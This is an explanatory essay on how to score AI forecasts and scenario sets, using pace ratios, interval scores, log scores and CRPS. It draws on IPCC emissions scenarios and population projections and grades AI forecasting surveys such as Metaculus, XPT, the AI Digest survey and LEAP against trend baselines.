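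An evaluator judging the accuracy of the published forecast should use 0.66, because readers could not have known about a corrected curve. The 1.04 is more relevant to judging the model behind the graph. Reporting only the higher figure would let forecasters replace a published prediction after seeing the outcome.

The same difficulty will arise in grading the end of 2026. The old model's path has AI systems completing tasks about three working weeks long 80% of the time by then, while a path that the group fitted to the story with its newer model has them completing tasks about a year long. The two paths differ by about four doublings, although both are supposed to run at the speed of *AI 2027*. Other values due at the end of 2026 leave less room for choice, including $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company.

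### Easy predictions and the wrong kind of miss

The group also graded the story's qualitative predictions for 2025 and found most of them on pace. Some were easy to get right. For instance, the story describes an AI company with a written document setting out how its models should behave, which Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge was already true when they published. Such items should not count as successes, because a forecaster who expected no progress would also have got them right.

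Others were vague. The story said companies would update their models "frequently", which a reader pointed out could mean anything from new versions every few months to daily retraining. Another reader noticed that a graph from April 2025 gave Agent-1, the story's late-2025 model, an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any real system of that time. It is hard to see how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if nothing like it existed. The story may have been right about how AI would be used while overstating its ability, but then the evaluator should grade those separately.

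Not all of the story's riskier claims held up. It gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at no more than two months. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", did well in the group's August review, but the section on mid-2026 did not. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which had apparently not happened, and the leading American company protects itself against major criminal hackers. Lifland and colleagues doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security, since neither was yet secure against AI agents.

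None of these misses has a sensible pace. If China's government never merges the projects, the scenario was wrong about the event rather than its timing. An evaluator should report such misses next to the ratio instead of assigning them a pace of zero.

The group's largest numerical error in August was on AI's prominence in public opinion, where its chosen survey showed no progress. In the discussion below the update, one author suggested that this category perhaps should not have counted, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and shortened the timelines. The argument is sound for predicting when AI will automate coding, but the miss still counts against *AI 2027* as a description of the world. It would be best to publish one ratio for the indicators that bear on technical progress and another for everything else, with the division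 fixed in advance.

### Why a pace ratio says nothing about calibration

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. A pace ratio can measure how far that guess was from events, but not whether the forecasters were as uncertain as they should have been.

Suppose two forecasters publish the same story. One is 80% sure that the true pace will fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other is 80% sure it will fall between 0.4 and 1.5. If the true pace turns out to be 0.65, both stories get the same grade, although the first forecaster was badly overconfident and the second was not.

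A scenario's pace ratio can fall below 1 even when its authors expected less progress than occurred. *AI 2027* follows a most likely year rather than a median, so its authors could expect real progress to be slower than in the story. The story puts a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median was 2030, 57 to 68 months after publication. He therefore expected a pace of only 0.34 to 0.40 times the story's. If events moved at 0.65 or 0.75 times the story's pace, they were slower than the story but faster than he expected.

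The August range of 70% to 90% reflects different choices of indicators and averages, so it does not supply the missing probabilities. Converted into dates, the range puts automated coding between March and October 2027, but Kokotajlo's own 80% range at the time was more than three years wide. Anyone who treated the pace range as a forecast would be far more confident than he was.

Scenario writers could solve this in future by publishing, along with the story, the probabilities they give to different paces at a stated date. For example, they might forecast a median pace of 0.7 after one year, with an 80% chance that it falls between 0.4 and 1.2. If they also fixed the list, the scales and the weights, an evaluator could score that forecast with the interval score or the CRPS. One scenario would still not be enough to judge their calibration, because its indicators tend to run fast or slow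 together.

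## Scoring a scenario set that has no central case

A pace ratio compares events with one scenario. If a publisher offers three scenarios and prefers none, the evaluator gets three ratios but no overall grade. The evaluator can instead check whether the outcome fell inside the set's range, find the scenario that came closest, calculate how probable the data are under each scenario, or weight the scenarios and score them as a single forecast.

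Suppose a publisher describes three scenarios for the time horizon of the best AI system. The horizon is one hour at the start, and a year later the actual horizon is about 5.3 hours.

| | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 12 months | 1 | 2 hours |
| Middle scenario | 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 hours |
| Fast scenario | 4 months | 3 | 8 hours |
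| Observed | 5 months | 2.4 | 5.3 hours |

### Range coverage, with a charge for width

The set runs from 1 to 3 doublings, so 2.4 falls inside it. That alone shows little, because a set running from 0 to 6 would also have contained it. The interval score penalizes width, so this set scores 2 and the wider one scores 6, where lower is better.

The score depends on the range's intended probability only when the outcome falls outside the range. Suppose a rival set runs from 1.8 to 2.2 doublings, which is 0.4 wide and misses the outcome by 0.2. If its publisher meant it as an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the miss and the score is 2.4, which is worse than the example's score of 2. If the publisher meant it as a two-thirds range, the penalty is six times the miss and the score is 1.6, which is better. Publishers of scenario sets rarely give this probability. Even when both ranges contain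 the outcome, comparing their widths is fair only if the publishers meant them to have about the same probability.

### Which scenario came closest

The fast scenario is closest in doublings, with an error of 0.60 compared with 0.69 for the middle scenario, but in hours the middle scenario is closest, with an error of 2.0 compared with 2.7 for the fast one. Even in doublings, a measured horizon just 3% shorter would have put the middle scenario ahead.

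A publisher who announces afterwards that "our fast scenario was off by only 0.6 doublings" is taking credit for a choice nobody made beforehand. A reader who had picked one of the three scenarios at random would have been off by 0.9 on average. Adding scenarios makes the closest one look even better. Someone who knows nothing about AI could write nine scenarios, one for every half doubling from 0 to 4, and one of them would be within 0.25 doublings of any outcome in that range.

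Officials can use the closest scenario as a description to help them decide which of their contingency plans to follow, but not as a score for the scenario set.

### How probable the data are under each scenario

Each scenario in the example was published as a single number, and none matches the actual outcome of 2.4. Taken literally, all three scenarios gave that outcome zero probability, so each gets an infinitely bad log score. The evaluator therefore has to supply an error band, meaning how far the outcome could fall from a scenario's number if that scenario were basically right. The band has to cover process noise, errors in measuring the horizon, and rounding by the scenario writers.

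Suppose the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*. The relative fit of each scenario is then

fit = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

where *d* is the distance in doublings between the scenario and the outcome. If *σ* is 0.5, the fits are 0.02 for slow, 0.39 for middle and 0.49 for fast. An evaluator who started with equal weights divides each fit by their total to get the updated weights. (The table rounds them so that each row adds up to 100%.)

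| Error band (*σ*, in doublings) | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 39% | 42% |

The data nearly rule out the slow scenario with the narrower band but leave it about a one-in-five chance with the wider one. Neither band separates the middle scenario from the fast one. The publisher provided neither band, so a result from only one row mostly reflects the evaluator's own assumption. It is better to choose the band before seeing the outcome, for instance from past variation in yearly growth, and to show the results for at least one alternative.

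Updated weights compare the scenarios only with one another, so they can't show whether the whole set missed. If 5 doublings had occurred and *σ* were 0.5, the fast scenario would have ended with almost all the weight, even though a result that high had a chance of only about 1 in 30,000 under that scenario. The evaluator should therefore also report how surprising the outcome is under each scenario. For the actual 2.4 doublings and a *σ* of 0.5, the chance of a result at least that far from the scenario's figure is 23% for fast, 17% for middle and 0.5% for slow.

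### Scoring a weighted mixture

Once the scenarios have weights and error bands, the set becomes an ordinary probability forecast. Its density at the outcome is

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃

where each *w* is a scenario's weight and each *f* on the right is the height of that scenario's normal curve at 2.4 doublings. The log score follows from *f* as usual.

The weights often come from someone other than the publisher, so the evaluator should report the range of scores across all reasonable weights. Suppose there are three scenarios and reasonable weights give each at least 10%. Because *f* is a weighted average, the best and worst log scores occur when one scenario gets 80% and the others 10% each, so the evaluator only has to check three combinations.

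| Weights (slow / middle / fast) | Log score, *σ* = 0.5 | Log score, *σ* = 1.0 | CRPS, no error band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.43 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.42 |

The CRPS in the last column can score bare numbers without an error band, but it still needs weights.

These scores are informative only when compared with another forecast's. Suppose a forecaster had published a normal curve centred on 1.2 doublings with a standard deviation of 1.0. Her log score is 1.64 and her CRPS is 0.75, so she beats the set only when the slow scenario gets 80% of the weight. If the middle and fast scenarios split the remaining weight equally, her log score is better once the slow scenario's weight exceeds about 47% with the narrow band, or about 75% with the wide one. An evaluator can fairly say that the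 set did better than her forecast for any reader who didn't strongly favour slow progress.

Comparing the mixture's score with that of the best-fitting scenario also shows how much a publisher would gain by choosing the closest scenario afterwards. With equal weights on three scenarios, the mixture's log score can be worse than the best-fitting scenario's by at most ln 3, or 1.10. With nine scenarios, the limit rises to 2.20. In the example, with a band of 0.5, the fast scenario alone scores 0.95 and the equal mixture scores 1.43, so the publisher's score is about half a point worse because it didn't say which scenario to believe.

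### Thirty years of emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have been checking emissions scenarios against events since at least 2006. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has relied on four generations of emissions scenarios since 1990. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, 2020) compared all four with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, two of the paper's co-authors, had helped produce some of the scenarios.

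Emissions stayed within the range of the three later sets. They rose above the range of the 1990 set after 2000, because that set had a baseline, a low-emissions scenario and two scenarios with climate policies, but none above the baseline. Emissions grew by about 1.8% a year from 1985 to 2020, including estimates for the last two years, compared with 1.7% in the highest scenario. Scoring only whether emissions fell inside the range would count this small miss the same as a huge one.

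The scenario closest to actual emissions kept changing, so anyone who picked a winner in 2007 would have had to withdraw that choice within a decade. From 1992 to 1998, emissions followed the middle-of-the-road and sustainability scenarios. They grew much faster between 1999 and 2012, and in 2007 one group of researchers argued that they were outpacing most of the fossil-intensive scenarios published in 2000. Growth then fell below 1% a year from 2013 to 2016, which brought emissions back to the centre of the scenario ranges.

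The good global fit also hid errors that cancelled out. The sets from 1992 and 2000 underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Within the OECD, emissions followed the bottom of the 1992 range and fell below the ranges of the two later sets. Non-fossil energy grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2017, while the 1992 scenarios projected 2.8% to 4.9%.

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) looks at where the outcome fell in the range of scenarios. It uses only baseline scenarios, which describe a world without new climate policies and in some cases without existing ones. From 2005 to 2017, emissions from energy use grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines for the IPCC's fifth report and 73% of those for its sixth.

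These percentages weight every scenario equally, so they partly reflect which modelling teams submitted scenarios to the IPCC and how many each team sent. They are not probabilities, and the 17% figure does not mean that the fifth report gave growth this slow a 17% chance.

Burgess and colleagues also worked out where the error came from. They split emissions into four factors:

CO₂ = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

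and subtracted the observed growth rate of each factor from the projected one. Most of the gap came from GDP per person, which grew more slowly than in most baselines in every region except Asia, and more slowly than in all the baselines for the sixth report. Leaving out the recession of 2008 and 2009 nearly removed the error for rich countries but made little difference in most other regions.

The two studies are compatible, since an outcome can lie inside a range and still be lower than most of the scenarios in it. But they suggest different remedies. Burgess and colleagues want scenarios updated more often and high-emission baselines dropped as reference cases. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues also find, in the companion article *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, that high emissions are increasingly unlikely if past tendencies continue, but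 they argue for keeping a wide range of scenarios because past growth has been so uneven.

### Population variants and energy outlooks

Official population projections usually come with a high, a medium and a low variant, and for a long time most agencies attached no probability to the range between high and low. *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections* (Keilman, 1997) evaluated twelve United Nations projections with starting years from 1950 to 1985. It scored only the medium variants, but it cites an earlier check by Inoue and Yu that covered all three. In 16 of their 21 comparisons for world population, all three variants erred in the same direction, which means the actual population fell outside the range.

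One reason is that the variants differed only in fertility. They shared a single assumption about mortality and usually one about migration, so the range left out two of the three things that change a population. Another reason is that the forecasters sometimes started from the wrong population figure. After China's 1953 census, the United Nations had to raise its estimate of the country's population by 100 million. Keilman subtracted the starting-year error from the errors in later years to separate bad starting data from bad assumptions.

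The United States Census Bureau has a better record. According to *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models*, several studies concluded that the range between its high and low projections typically had about a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome, provided that birth and death rates vary about as much in the future as they did in the past. When a publisher gives no probability for its range, a scorer can estimate one from a track record like this and use it to set the penalty for a miss.

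The width of a range is hard to interpret without a stated probability. An official French forecast puts the population in 2070 between 66.1 and 87.6 million, but Keilman (2020) points out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* that nobody can tell whether this is a 30%, a 60% or a 90% range. Forecasts that state a probability can still differ widely in how much uncertainty they show. Keilman compares two 80% ranges for France, both for 46 or 47 years ahead, and one is 6.9 million people wide while the other is 25.7 million wide. An evaluator can eventually score both, however, because each has a stated probability.

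Keilman scored probabilistic forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway against outcomes. To his knowledge, nobody had done this before with data the forecasters had not seen. The forecasts of total population for the Netherlands and Norway scored quite well, but the French one scored badly because it started from an incorrect population figure.

One scoring rule adds the forecast's variance to the squared distance between its mean and the outcome, and lower scores are better. This rule rewards false certainty, although it is convenient for scenario sets because it needs weights but no error bands. A forecaster who thinks that 1 and 3 doublings are equally likely can expect a score of 2 if she says so and a score of 1 if she claims to be certain of 2 doublings. The CRPS doesn't reward false certainty.

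There is less evidence on energy outlooks. The International Energy Agency publishes an outlook every year with several scenarios, including one in which governments keep their current policies. Burgess and colleagues mention that in recent years this agency and others underestimated the growth of solar and wind power and the decline of coal, but they don't say by how much. If an agency repeats the same mistake in five annual editions, that is closer to one error than to five independent ones. Some of the underestimation may also come from policies that changed after publication, which a current-policies scenario excludes by design.

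Burgess and colleagues also compare the IPCC baselines with the agency's projections to 2040. This comparison can show that a scenario disagrees with newer expectations, but not whether the scenario is accurate, because the agency's figures are forecasts too.

### What carries over to AI

An error in the starting value can change how the scenarios score. Suppose that in the invented example METR later finds that the best system's horizon was 1.3 hours at publication rather than one hour. Growth over the year then falls from 2.4 doublings to 2.0, and the middle scenario becomes clearly the closest. Pedersen and colleagues compared growth rates for much the same reason, since their databases disagreed about the starting levels of population, GDP and energy use. An evaluator of AI scenarios should also compare growth rates, and report how the result changes if the starting value does.

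A good overall match can hide errors that cancel out, as it did with emissions. AI time horizons could follow the middle scenario because companies spent more than expected but made less progress per dollar than expected. If a publisher gives separate figures for spending, computing power and capability, the evaluator should check each one.

The population variants are a reason to check which factors a scenario set holds fixed. A range of AI scenarios that differ only in how fast the technology improves may be too narrow if chip supply or government policy could also change.

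AI scenario sets have no track record like the Census Bureau's. The OECD and British sets both date from 2026 and have no earlier editions to show how often such ranges contain the outcome. Even demographers have only about 25 years of data on how probabilistic population forecasts perform, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026), which tests such a forecast for Norway covering 2003 to 2023. Until AI publishers have a record, an evaluator has to try several probabilities for the range.

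AI scenarios diverge much faster than emissions scenarios. In the families of emissions scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues describe, average growth to 2100 ranges from −0.4% to 1.8% a year. At those rates, the highest path takes more than thirty years to reach double the lowest. In the AI example, the fast scenario's horizon is four times the slow one's after a single year.

Evaluators of AI scenarios can learn something useful in a year or two. If horizons grew by another 2.4 doublings in the second year, and the errors in the two years were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.0, the slow scenario's weight would fall from 19% to about 10%. The middle and fast scenarios would have 43% and 48%. Further years at the same pace would hardly separate those two, because that pace is almost halfway between theirs.

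### The dispute over whether scenarios are forecasts

Many scenario writers would object to scoring scenarios for accuracy. A hospital that rehearses for a major fire hasn't made a mistake if no fire breaks out. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AI scenarios to prepare, as defence planners do, and add that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. If scenarios are meant for preparation, comparing them with events doesn't measure how well they serve that purpose.

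Scoring could make scenario sets less useful, because publishers who expect a grade have a reason to drop extreme scenarios, which may be the ones planners most need. In the invented example, leaving out the slow scenario would have cut the width of the range from 2 to 1.29 and improved the equal-weight log score, with a band of 0.5, from 1.43 to 1.05. But the set would have given officials one fewer contingency to prepare for.

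A scenario can also fail to come true because people heeded it. If governments read a high-emissions scenario and cut emissions in response, the gap between the scenario and the outcome is a success for the warning. This is a serious objection to grading any scenario that serves as a warning. However, Burgess and colleagues trace most of the shortfall in emissions up to 2017 to slower economic growth, which climate policies were not designed to cause, so heeded warnings explain less of the climate record than one might expect.

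The main reply is that readers use scenarios as forecasts whatever the publisher intended. Statistics Norway distinguishes a projection, which can be any estimate of the future population, even an unlikely one, from a forecast, which is the most probable one. But *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman 1998) scores only the medium variant because users most often take it as the best guess. Burgess and colleagues describe the same habit in climate research. Two major reports avoided the phrase "business as usual" but still used a very high-emissions scenario as their reference, which can suggest to readers that it shows what will happen without climate policy. Burgess told his university's news service (CU Boulder 2020) that for making policy "we should be using the most realistic scenarios possible".

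A scenario set wide enough to contain any outcome can never be wrong, but it gives officials no reason to prepare for one future rather than another. Even planners who don't want probabilities need to know when to drop a scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, officials should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Using such triggers is an informal way of asking how probable the data are under each scenario. Sarma and colleagues also want independent researchers to compare the predictions of influential models of AI progress with outcomes.

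The objection about extreme scenarios is strong enough that evaluators shouldn't score every scenario in a set the same way. Burgess and colleagues distinguish exploratory scenarios, which may be extreme on purpose, from those meant to inform policy, and say that the two need different evaluation. AI publishers could apply this by labelling each scenario in advance as either part of the range they expect or a stress test. Evaluators would then score only the expected range, so a publisher could add a frightening stress test without hurting its score. For the expected range, publishers should follow Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2001), who ask in *Norway's Uncertain Demographic Future* for a range of possible outcomes with a probability attached.

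## Comparing forecasters with simple baselines and with each other

A score means little until the evaluator has scored something else on the same questions. The usual comparison is a baseline forecast, such as "no change". Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

This works for any score where lower is better. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

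Suppose it rains on one day in ten in some city, and a weather forecaster there has an average Brier score of 0.06. Saying "50%" every day would score 0.25, so her skill against that baseline is 0.76. Saying "10%" every day would score 0.09, so the same forecasts have a skill of only 0.33 against that baseline.

### Two trends to beat

In AI forecasting, "the trend continues" can mean very different forecasts depending on when the trend line starts. In METR's January 2026 data, the 50% time horizon doubles about every 196 days if the line starts in 2019, but about every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, the longer trend multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the recent one by 17.

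Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, faced this choice when she forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster.

Multiplying five hours by 3.6 gives a long-run baseline of about 18 hours, and multiplying it by 17 gives a recent-trend baseline of about 86 hours. If the evaluator measures errors in doublings, Cotra beats the long-run baseline if the outcome is above about 21 hours, and she beats the recent-trend baseline if it is below about 45. At 60 hours, she would beat the first but not the second, so whether she did better than simple extrapolation would depend on which baseline the evaluator used.

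Neither window was obviously correct in January. The longer one includes years when progress may have been slower for reasons that no longer apply. The shorter one contains fewer models, so two or three strong releases can make its trend much steeper. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised the doubling time in their forecasts, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. The writer Benjamin Todd had the same difficulty in early 2025. He says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that his forecasts from that time often fell halfway between the two trends and were too low.

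A trend baseline also depends on the scale used to extend it. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, a straight line puts the next score at 30%, while another doubling puts it at 40%. Todd lists ignoring this among his mistakes. But a score above 50% can't double, so the logit scale is safer for tests that AI systems are close to mastering.

Ideally, whoever collects the forecasts also records the baselines on the same day, including their window and scale. An evaluator who starts later should report skill against both trends.

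### Metaculus's questions before 2023

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 had clear outcomes. Open Philanthropy (2023) compared the site's combined forecast when each question closed with a very undemanding baseline, an even spread of probability over the whole range of possible answers. About 70% of the forecasts beat it. On Metaculus's log score, where zero means no better than that baseline and higher is better, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, even though this tournament offered prize money.

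Overall, the forecasts leaned neither high nor low, because errors in different categories cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

Open Philanthropy suspects that some of these questions weren't really about AI. Some were about a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers in a six-month period, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The outcome fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have fallen below the 10th only a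 quarter as often as between the 10th and the 50th.

A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, which included top forecasters and AI safety experts, did better. Its average log score was 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities, and its forecasts weren't skewed in either direction. Alexander likewise judged the 2016 survey of researchers "just right" overall, although he counted more early arrivals than late ones. The older record therefore doesn't show that people always underestimate AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's questions came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

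### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

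Four of these were about AI test results: competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension on long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
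| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are probably the chances that each group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, not 100%. Both groups were below 50%, and superforecasters were much further below it, but this could partly be bad luck because there were only four outcomes and they were related.

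Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both AI and climate, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. This may explain the similar overall scores, which hide the difference between the two fields. On climate, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

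Participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

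That result depends heavily on which questions had resolved. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. But on the Olympiad question, the same rule would have given AI no chance of a gold medal. People can beat baselines on other subjects too. Sarma and colleagues point to a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By tracking accuracy, its organisers found people and methods that did substantially better than the baselines.

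### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's survey asked directly about fast-moving AI indicators. Its 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

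The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column shows skill relative to "no change", calculated from absolute error for quantities and from Brier score for yes/no questions.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
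| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity risk to medium | Low | 60% | Yes | 0.84 |
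| OpenAI raises chemical, biological and nuclear risk to high | Medium | 30% | Yes | 0.51 |
| OpenAI raises model autonomy risk to medium | Low | 65% | Yes | 0.88 |
| OpenAI raises persuasion risk to high | Medium | 40% | Void | – |

The median forecast beat "no change" on every question with an outcome except public concern, where its error was nearly eight times that of "no change". A handful of respondents forecast more than 5%, some because they expected worries about jobs and safety to push AI up the list of national problems. Epoch AI suspects that most people simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Because the figures are so small, the ratio between the errors depends on the starting value. With the alternative of 0.38%, the median forecast's error is between five and six times as large as that of "no change".

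A "no change" baseline is easy to beat when everyone expects the indicator to rise. On revenue, the forecasters' error was 44% smaller than the baseline's, but they still predicted only about half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. The baseline is also weak on the risk questions, because it assigns zero probability to a change in OpenAI's rating. On the three risk questions that have resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

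The excellent result on FrontierMath is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced scores for its model o3 that raised the best score on the test from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-2025 check of the survey, o3 had passed the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. Epoch AI finds that the median before o3 was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, almost exactly the right answer, because their errors were in opposite directions.

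The final RE-Bench score of 1.13, where 1 matches a human expert, also needs some caution because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Other leading models might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score.

The forecasters missed by more on Cybench than on any other benchmark. Many who explained their answers called the test hard but did not extend its existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench may look dangerous.

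Respondents could also give 80% ranges. Across all seven quantities, about 77% of the valid ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal 80%. But coverage varied from 87% for SWE-bench Verified, where respondents were slightly too cautious, to 58% for revenue, where they were badly overconfident.

### Rankings depend on when people answered

People who answered the 2025 survey after o3 was announced knew much more than those who answered before. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that his colleague Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. Another colleague, Jonas Vollmer, came 10th overall and 8th among the 275 who answered afterwards. They had the same rank within their groups, though Kokotajlo's group was half the size, but the overall ranking makes Vollmer look much better. Lifland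 kept his own name off the leaderboard because he decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, AI's speedup of programmers and public opinion. Nobody can score the full set before the year ends. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons, calculated on 31 December. The survey sets the method in advance so that the argument about windows can't start again after the result is known.

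Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, forecast the same question in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In one snapshot, they gave about a 50% chance to a doubling time below four months. They gave 18% to less than three months, the range that includes the 89-day trend, and 11% to more than six months, which includes the 196-day trend.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 so far

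Some of the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low well before the year ended. In spring, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

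Even without that result, these forecasts look cautious compared with a trend baseline. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, it reaches about 3.7 hours by the end of December on the long-run trend and about 11 hours on the recent trend. All three medians were below both figures. Todd, a panel member, predicted 6 hours, which is roughly midway between the two when measured in doublings.

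The panel also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming competition problems that its maintainers keep updating. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

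The 33% is for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's post, there were only 15 of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd says that AI reached 53% on the benchmark by the end of 2025, but he doesn't name the problem set. His figure matches the best score on medium problems in the benchmark's first published results, when no model solved any hard ones, but it would also match eight out of 15 on another hard set. An evaluator should use 33% as the minimum for the question LEAP asked and leave out the 53% unless someone can trace it.

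Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert's forecast amounted to about two correct answers. At the time of the survey, the best four models had solved one each. According to the same comment, they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 only raised the number solved by at least one AI from three to five. The experts' forecast was too low, but the jump from one to five in the best single model's score overstates how much AI as a whole had improved.

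| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
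| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The last three rows come from Todd. His forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, yet the best score already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026, so the 40% and the 94% may come from different versions of the test.

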